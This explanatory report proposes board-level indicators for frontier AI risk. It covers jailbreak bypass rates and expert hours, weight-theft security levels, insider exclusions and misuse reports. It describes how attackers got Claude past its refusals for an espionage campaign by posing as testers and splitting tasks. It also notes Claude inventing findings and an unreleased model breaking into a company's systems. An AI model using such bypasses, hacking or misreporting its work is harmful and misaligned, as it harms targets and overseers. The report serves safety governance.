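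In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical capability level. The company thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. This alert came a step earlier than OpenAI's warning about Astra, because the testers still believed the model was below the critical level. The method works only if models improve between tests by less than the safety margin. On FrontierCyber, a margin of 20 points would have been too small for the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

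### What OpenAI had promised to stop

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical cybersecurity level until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. The 2025 document gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. On a strict reading, a Critical model should therefore have stopped all further development until OpenAI wrote the missing standards.

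According to Axios, OpenAI interpreted its duty as slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The text gives this reading some support, because another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development. That requirement makes sense only if development can continue. A total halt could also have delayed the safeguards themselves, since developers have to test and train a model to make it safer. OpenAI said it moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first.

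The order of events also helped OpenAI. On August 7 the company had not yet designated Astra as Critical, so the halt clause arguably did not apply. It announced the designation on September 1 together with a finding that the safeguards were sufficient, so it never publicly acknowledged at once that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards fell short. A company can avoid almost any halt clause by delaying the formal finding until its safeguards are ready. To close this gap, the clause would have to take effect when the developer "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical, and list the work that may continue.

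*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had identified a related weakness. It said that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The author was also moderately worried about the thresholds, particularly the cyber ones. OpenAI's reporting on Astra supports the first concern. The company published figures for the model's safeguards, including a 91.5% refusal rate on a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, but didn't publish a minimum that a Critical model had to meet. The figures show that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether it did well enough.

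Chief executive Sam Altman also described the slowdown as a matter of judgement. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. The company did act, somewhat to its own disadvantage, but a limit is supposed to work even when the people in charge don't feel that capabilities have moved too far ahead.

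The framework was also out of date by OpenAI's own account. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. When it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, Axios noted that most of the text dated back to 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 version, which its announcement still linked to.

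OpenAI had apparently not published its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, does not replace the Preparedness Framework but describes it as its foundation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, covers containment during research, alignment tests before internal use and protections after release, but it is not a new version either. Critical is still the highest rating on the cybersecurity scale, so a successor far more capable than Astra would get the same rating, and the board would need another indicator to distinguish the two.

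## Anthropic's classifiers and government red-teaming: how often safeguards are bypassed

A bypass rate is the share of attempts, under stated test conditions, that get past a model's safeguards. It is the obvious control indicator for misuse, and OpenAI cited a version of it when it released Astra. But a safeguard with a low bypass rate can still fail against an attacker who tries many times and reuses whatever works. Evaluators can also measure how many hours an expert needs to find a bypass and how many days the company needs to repair it.

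### Classifiers and universal jailbreaks

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often get an answer anyway by rewording the request, which is called a jailbreak. A safeguard classifier adds a second layer of protection. It is usually a separate AI system that scores each conversation for danger and blocks the answer if the score passes a cutoff. A lower cutoff stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions.

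*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, while the other rescored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and could stop it midway. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it called a constitution. For example, explaining high-school chemistry was permitted, and purifying restricted chemicals was forbidden. A language model then wrote training examples of both kinds. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

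Classifiers can also pass a request to another model instead of blocking it. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, detect cybersecurity work, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single approaches that work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. If a project needs ten correct answers, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting each one has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. A universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time raises that chance to 60%. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model to argue that imperfect safeguards can still greatly reduce the help a novice gets, though they present it as an illustration, not an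 estimate.

### Anthropic's tests

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

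Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours red-teaming, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the graders required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a more permissive version for chemical weapons that needed less computing power, and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

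The 86% figure also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts, a model with ordinary refusal training and no classifiers gave harmful answers to only about 14%, probably because the testers had changed their questions to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers, it gave harmful answers to 0.5%. A board that saw 14% one quarter and 86% the next could mistake a change in the test for a collapse in the safeguards.

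One apparent universal jailbreak in the human test came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing should therefore cover the whole product as customers will use it. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak against the first generation, an exception to its otherwise clean record.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. The second judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. The third screens all traffic with a classifier that takes little compute and passes about 10% to a stronger one. The final design's first screen reuses calculations the model has already made, which adds almost no compute, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The table counts high-risk bypasses, meaning attacks that answered more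 than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Added compute (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
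| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large fall in cost is the firmest result here, while the fall in bypasses is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version could therefore be no more robust than the old one and have produced this result by luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

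Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but the result depends on who is attacking as well as on the safeguard. The bounty programme for the two-stage design also found no universal jailbreak, yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

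### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, partly because a publicly known weakness was enough for the first while the second required a new attack.

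Both systems still failed, and by then AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The main advantage of measuring time is that it shows the roughly fortyfold improvement, whereas a yes-or-no indicator would have shown only two failures.

Progress was also very uneven. Davies's talk on AISI's work, *State of Jailbreaks*, put the time needed to bypass safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build their strongest classifiers for biology alone, so a board that sees only the biology figure might wrongly assume that the other safeguards are equally good. The board also can't assume that a more capable model resists attacks better, because AISI found, in data from a public attack competition, that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

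When AISI tested GPT-5.6 in 2026, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI reported that these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers would probably need longer because they lack help that AISI's testers had, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and a live view of the monitor's reasoning.

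Claude Fable 5 did better. Anthropic said that AISI, the US government and other outside testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and its sister model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). This does not mean that none exists, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### What Astra's 91.5% means

In the cyber jailbreak tests reported in the OpenAI system card, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 95% ranges are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

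The test conditions limit the conclusions these numbers support. Other AI models wrote the attacks, with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so the test was especially hard on GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them. OpenAI also tested the models without the classifiers that protect the product.

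If Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts, 8.5% succeed. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts and each has the same chance, whatever happened before:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83%

In five attempts, the same attacker would have a 93% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% against Astra. Astra is clearly better, but someone who kept trying for an afternoon would probably still get an answer from the unguarded model. A model would have to refuse about 99.5% of attempts to keep the attacker's chance of success over 20 attempts below 10%.

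The classifiers make a bypass less likely. In a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6's monitoring system flagged 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. If Astra's monitors did equally well, and missed cases at random, only about 1.6% of attempts would get past both layers. The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would then be 28%.

Real attempts are not independent, though. If one prompt works, the attacker can use it again, so the next attempt may have a close to 100% chance of success. Attackers also learn from failures. On the other hand, someone who keeps repeating a prompt that doesn't work may never succeed. OpenAI partly deals with this in a second test, in which an attacking model adjusts its approach during the conversation. The defending model passes only if it withstands all of a set number of attacks. This test is much closer to the real problem than an average over single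 attempts.

The other calculation applies to tests in which every attempt fails. A safeguard that can be bypassed 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of blocking 300 independent attempts in a row. If all 300 attempts fail, a tester can therefore rule out bypass rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 attempts without a bypass.

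A dashboard that reports a bypass rate of zero should therefore also report the number of trials. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak against GPT-5.6 succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after repairs. This is good evidence that the repairs worked against that attack, but very little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop the next one, however many trials OpenAI ran.

### Hours, attempts or days

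Of the three units, expert hours to a universal jailbreak belongs on a board's dashboard because it measures the effort an attacker needs to achieve the kind of bypass that matters most. The rate per attempt is still useful to engineers, who can run the same attacks on every new version overnight to see whether something broke. But the rate depends on which attacks are in the set, so a board cannot easily tell whether 8.5% is good or terrible.

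Counting human hours also has problems, because an automated attack might take ten minutes of a person's time and a huge amount of computing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and an indicator that counted only human hours would leave these out. The result also depends on whose hours are counted. Whoever found the one high-risk bypass in Anthropic's final version took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736. The total is better because it includes the testers who failed, although hours from amateurs will inflate it.

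The same rule of thumb works for hours. If bypasses turn up at a steady rate, going 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak is still consistent with one about every 580 hours. Three experts working full time would reach 580 hours in roughly five weeks, which a state or a large criminal group could easily manage.

Since testers have broken the safeguards on nearly every system, a board should also want to know how many days the company takes to fix a known bypass. OpenAI promised a round-the-clock response to new jailbreaks of Astra and said it was working with other companies on a common system for rating them, but it didn't say how long a repair takes. Repair time can't be the main indicator because it is counted only from when the company learns of the bypass, so a company that never looked for jailbreaks would have an excellent record.

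A company can also make its repair time look shorter by blocking only the exact prompt that testers reported, while close variants still work. A repair should therefore count as complete only when a new team has tried variants and failed to bypass the safeguard. Repair time doesn't apply to open-weight models, since the developer can't patch copies that other people have downloaded.

A developer can improve any of these indicators by making its model refuse more of everything, so the dashboard also needs the rate of wrongful refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that a researcher who studies viruses would notice.

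### A trigger level and a limit

Fewer expert hours mean higher risk, so the trigger level has to be a higher number than the limit. The entry below proposes a trigger level of one working week of expert time and a limit of one working day. Both are judgements, not results of a risk model.

| Part | Proposed entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Total hours that outside experts spend on the finished product, with all safeguards on, before one of them finds a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks |
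| Trigger level | Under 40 hours |
| Action at the trigger level | The head of safeguards hears within one working day. The company repairs the flaw and a second team retests the product, all within 14 days |
| Limit | Under 8 hours, or a repair that misses the 14-day deadline |
| Action at the limit | Release stops. If the product is already public, only vetted customers keep its advanced hacking functions. The chief executive and the board's safety committee hear within 24 hours |
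| Return to normal | 120 expert hours of retesting without a universal jailbreak |

The 120 hours follow from the rule of thumb. If experts needed 40 hours on average, they would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing in 120. Three people can do that much testing in a week. The company should record computing costs and the testers' level of access next to the reading, and keep a separate entry for biological weapons.

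This is a demanding standard. The stronger of AISI's two systems, at just over 7 hours, would have missed the limit, and GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards probably would have too. OpenAI could fairly object that AISI's testers could see inside the monitor, and a company might set a lower limit for tests with that much access. It could also set a lower limit for a less capable model, since a jailbreak would do less damage. For a model at Astra's level, a day of expert work seems like little effort for an attacker.

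### When a new attack appears

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Suppose that in January a company's experts had needed 60 hours to find a jailbreak, well above the trigger level, and had spent most of that time inventing an attack. If a tool now does the inventing, the same experts might need 20 minutes in February, although nobody has changed the model or its safeguards. The January figure would then overstate the time needed by a factor of 180.

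OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely with the test used. At launch, the model gave safe responses to 94.3% of the most severe requests in a biology test. In the jailbreak tests that OpenAI later published with Astra, it refused only 10.3% of the attacks in the severe biology category. Neither test included the product's classifiers. The jailbreak tests used attacks built to beat earlier models and, as OpenAI points out, don't represent ordinary traffic, but someone trying to bypass safeguards wouldn't send ordinary requests.

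A monthly schedule is therefore too slow for this indicator. The company should also retest whenever someone publishes a new kind of attack or reports one privately, and whenever a bypass turns up in live traffic. Until the retest is finished, the dashboard should mark the old reading as expired. If the experts can't start within a few days, it would be safest to act as though the model had reached the trigger level.

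## Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard: measuring the protection of model weights

Bypass rates and expert hours measure attacks on a product that the developer still controls. The product's classifiers, account bans and monitors all run on the developer's servers, so they don't affect someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs the model on other machines. The stolen model would still tend to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief could probably remove that tendency with some further training.

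Running a stolen model is also cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a trained model. As with an open-weight model, the developer can't patch the stolen copy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

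| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
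| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

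Developers now use the scale in their own policies. Google DeepMind's policy recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. The 2025 version required Anthropic to protect models that dramatically speed up AI research from theft by state-level attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the 2026 rewrite turned some such commitments into recommendations.

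*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' defences, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for the scale's top level. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply five similar levels to research secrets, which a thief can obtain in a brief conversation.

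A security level is too coarse to serve as a board's only indicator. A company is at SL3 whether it lacks one SL4 measure or all of them, and it could stay there for years while its protection slowly got worse.

### What ASL-3 requires

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that becomes stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed the stronger protections, but it could not rule that out. ASL-3 has one standard for preventing misuse of the product, which the classifiers help meet, and another for preventing theft of the weights.

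The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), these include criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers running broad, untargeted attacks. The standard does not cover about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's, or states that specifically target Anthropic.

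Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and it sets decoys to expose intruders. Its earlier plans for ASL-3 included fake model weights.

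The standard contains few numbers. The clearest is an expectation that 5–10% of employees will work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%. This percentage is a weak control indicator because it measures effort, so hiring ten more security engineers would raise it even if they fixed none of the known vulnerabilities.

### The change eight days before activation

On May 14, 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers the standard covers. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

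The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders are classed as basic.

Two dangers call for ASL-3 security. The first is that a model could help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic worries here about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The second danger is a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. In that case, Anthropic is mainly concerned that the model might sabotage the company's work, which it could do without being stolen.

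Critics disputed both parts. An insider might steal the weights for money and then sell or publish them, giving the large numbers of people Anthropic worries about access to a model without safeguards. A stolen model that can do research could also help a careless or hostile competitor. Criminal gangs, which the standard still covers, often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't protected against that employee may not be protected against the gang.

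The timing also made critics suspect that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard. The change could also have an innocent explanation, such as temporary measures that met the old wording but cost too much to keep. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, partly because Anthropic hasn't published how many people count as sophisticated insiders. To its credit, Anthropic published the change with its reasons, though Anthropic (2026) describes it on its policy page as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

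Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the number of excluded people is very small and their accounts are hard to hijack. The argument is much weaker if most of the technical staff can request access. RAND's SL3 explicitly covers insiders, so a company could meet the revised ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3.

A company's measured success at stopping theft can depend heavily on which attackers it counts. Suppose a company stages ten thefts of its model weights, six by outsiders and four by employees with access to the weights. It stops all six outsiders and two of the employees, a success rate of 80%. If it then decides that such employees are out of scope, the rate rises to 100%, although its security has not improved. A board should therefore see a separate success rate for each kind of attacker, including those the company has chosen not to defend against.

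Anthropic has since moved partway back towards covering insiders. When it activated ASL-3, it promised to improve its protections against more sophisticated insiders. Its 2026 policy also includes a recommendation, not binding on Anthropic, that developers of models that automate research guard against malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive.

### Turning the controls into indicators

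Anthropic publishes its controls but no regular readings of how well they work. These six candidate indicators follow mostly from its lists:

| Candidate indicator | Leading or lagging | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People with standing access to the weights | Leading | It omits people who can get access on request |
| Share of access to weights under two-person approval | Leading | It omits unlogged access, and approvers may agree to everything |
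| Days taken to install security updates | Leading | An average can hide one neglected server |
| Open exceptions to security rules | Leading | Staff can turn an exception into a new rule |
| Time to detect a simulated theft | Leading | Testers may repeat attacks that the defenders know |
| Alerts from decoys | Lagging | Zero can mean no intruders or a broken decoy |

Standing access is the simplest of these to count, and Anthropic planned in 2024 to remove lasting, high-privilege access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could never be secure unless the company cut authorised access to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A board could start by asking how many people have standing access and how many could get it within a day. Outsiders could also have used the second number to judge how much Anthropic's footnote mattered.

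The target for two-person approval should be 100%, because a thief needs only one route around the rule. The company should also track the share of requests that approvers refuse. If they refuse none in a year, either staff ask only for what they need or nobody reads the requests. The security team can find out which is true by submitting a few requests with bad reasons.

RAND's 2024 benchmarks provide starting limits for update times. At SL2, staff devices must install security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21. These limits now look generous because models like Astra can turn known flaws into working attacks, so an attacker may be able to exploit a newly published flaw within hours. The reading should show how long updates take on the slowest machines that can reach the weights, since attackers will look for those.

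A decoy alert is a lagging indicator because it comes after an intruder has got in. It is still one of the most useful indicators here, since it can come before the intruder steals the real weights. Testers should set off each decoy regularly to confirm that it works.

Detection time means little unless the board also knows how long a theft takes:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave unnoticed

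At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a hypothetical model's 2 terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. If the company caps unexplained outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days. A security team that needs 24 hours to notice would be far too late in the first case but would have more than 17 days left to stop the theft in the second. The company could set the trigger level where detection takes a quarter of the copying time, and the limit at half. Those fractions are judgements, but the ratio of detection time to copying time stays meaningful when models grow or the network changes.

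This calculation depends on the outbound data cap, which Anthropic called preliminary in 2025. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work. The caps also don't stop someone from physically carrying out a disk that contains the weights.

### How little a few exercises prove

Realistic simulated thefts take weeks of skilled work, so a company may run only a handful a year. If it detects four out of five, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. With a true rate of 28%, the company would still detect at least four thefts in about one of every forty sets of five tests, and with a true rate of 99%, it would miss at least one in about one of every twenty sets. Even detecting all five is compatible with a true rate of 48%.

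A board that sees the rate rise from 60% one year to 80% the next has therefore learned almost nothing, because the difference is a single exercise. Fifty exercises with 40 detections would narrow the interval to between 66% and 90%. No company will stage 50 full break-ins a year, but companies can automate simpler ones. RAND lists automated attempts to take the weights among the SL4 measures, and a company could run them every night to check that the alarms still work.

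For the few full exercises, the board should read an account of each simulated theft that the defenders missed, with the date by which the company will close the route the testers used. The interval also assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks. If the testers never try to bribe an employee, running more exercises won't measure how the company would handle bribery.

### Incidents at developers

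Known thefts of leading models are rare. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Attackers have more often reached other assets of developers or their suppliers. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The New York Times reported a year later that OpenAI had told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023, but had not told the public or the FBI.

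In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken trade secrets before a planned move to OpenAI. An insider exclusion can leave out people in his position. That November, an intruder accessed OpenAI's customer data through Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. The data included names and email addresses but no model weights. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI responded quickly, announcing the breach the next day, but a board indicator that measures response time from when the company receives the data would miss the previous 16 days.

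In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Training a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, can copy some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. This is the largest publicly known case of copying a model's behaviour. Anthropic said it was sharing technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but it did not publish when its board was told.

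None of the six indicators above would have changed. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary heavy user could reach, so a per-account limit might not have helped either. A company needs a seventh indicator that measures the combined traffic of accounts that share payment details, network addresses or patterns of questions. Anthropic had dropped protection against distillation from its lower standard, ASL-2, in October 2024, reasoning that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for it to matter.

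Developers also have to watch for break-ins that start inside the company, since an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

### What the board should hear at once

Anthropic's 2025 policy required prompt notice to the board when a violation of the policy posed a material risk, and allowed quarterly summaries for minor cases. The 2026 version keeps a similar rule for substantiated reports of noncompliance. Neither sets a deadline in hours. Both rules apply only when someone has broken the policy, so a theft of model weights would not trigger them if Anthropic had complied fully. The 2025 policy did promise procedures and exercises for incidents involving the weights, so Anthropic may have a stricter unpublished rule.

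Outsiders have little chance to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers, Anthropic among them, sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A published escalation rule could be short:

| Event | Proposed deadline for telling the board's safety committee |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the company has the weights, or the company can't rule it out | 4 hours |
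| An intruder touches real or decoy weights | 24 hours |
| A group of linked accounts copies the model's behaviour on a large scale | 24 hours |
| A supplier with access to the weights reports a break-in | 24 hours |
| A simulated theft succeeds without anyone noticing | 5 working days |
| Executives want to exclude a kind of attacker or suspend two-person approval | Before the change takes effect |

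The deadlines are judgements. They should run from the first credible sign, because an investigation can take weeks. If the security team can't explain an alert within 24 hours, it should treat the alert as a real intrusion. The board will hear some false alarms as a result, but that is a minor drawback when the company can't undo a theft and a director who hears early can still ask whether to cut the connection.

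The last row would have applied to Anthropic's footnote. Anthropic's policy already required the board to approve the change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. But the directors could have approved it without knowing how many employees the new wording excluded, or whether the company could have met the standard under the old wording. Executives who propose such a change should have to give the board both facts in writing.

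## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude: what misuse reports measure

Developers also learn about risk from the people they catch misusing their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have teams that investigate suspicious activity, shut down the accounts behind it and publish some of the cases. A board could use these cases as an indicator, but a count would not show how serious each one was. The hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would have added only one to the count, although the company considered it a significant escalation.

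### How Anthropic found the campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

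Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, after it had gone on long enough to stand out. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published the case on November 13, about two months after detection.

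Anthropic didn't say when the misuse began, so outsiders can't tell how long the company took to notice it. It also didn't say when its board learned of the misuse.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and, according to Anthropic's announcement, stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

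### Doubts about the account

Many outsiders were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported disagreement over how autonomous the operation was. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also questioned the account. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* described independent security researchers who disputed that the automation was unprecedented.

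There are good reasons to treat Anthropic's account with caution. Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on the pace and volume of requests, and it didn't define a unit of work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their logs. Its announcement originally said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

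Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, is the closest thing to a reply. Anthropic wrote that the 2025 group's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and this time it published technical traces for many cases. That makes the original account more plausible, though most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic. The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that nobody could verify the new findings either.

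The dispute over how much Claude did on its own matters less to a board than to the public, because directors can ask to see the logs. Even if Claude did only half the work, a state-backed group used the company's product to break into several organisations.

### What a lagging indicator can still reveal

Misuse reports are lagging indicators because investigators can only write them after someone has misused a model. A board can still learn something from them about future harm.

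One case can show that misuse has become more severe. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic reported on an attacker who used Claude in break-ins but directed the work closely. A few months later, GTG-1002 left most of the work to the model.

A case can also reveal a new kind of user. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14 of them. According to Anthropic, campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A company that assumes only states and large gangs can attack on this scale should revise its risk model after one such case.

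People sometimes use a model's ability before the developer has a test for it. Anthropic found customers using Claude to develop software for guided rockets and drone swarms, and developed new tests of weapons engineering alongside its report on those cases. Hackers also got useful work out of older or weaker models. None of the hacking cases in the 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, so a board that watched only the newest model's test scores would have missed these cases.

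### The counting problem

The number of cases that a company reports depends on how much misuse there is and on how much of it the company detects:

reported cases = true cases × share detected

| | True cases | Share detected | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Second year | 300 | 40% | 120 |

In this invented example, misuse falls by 40% but the reported figure rises by 20%. The opposite error is more dangerous. If true cases rose to 800 while detection fell to 10%, the company would report 80 cases and the board would think misuse had fallen. A limit on the number of cases would also give staff a reason to search less thoroughly for misuse.

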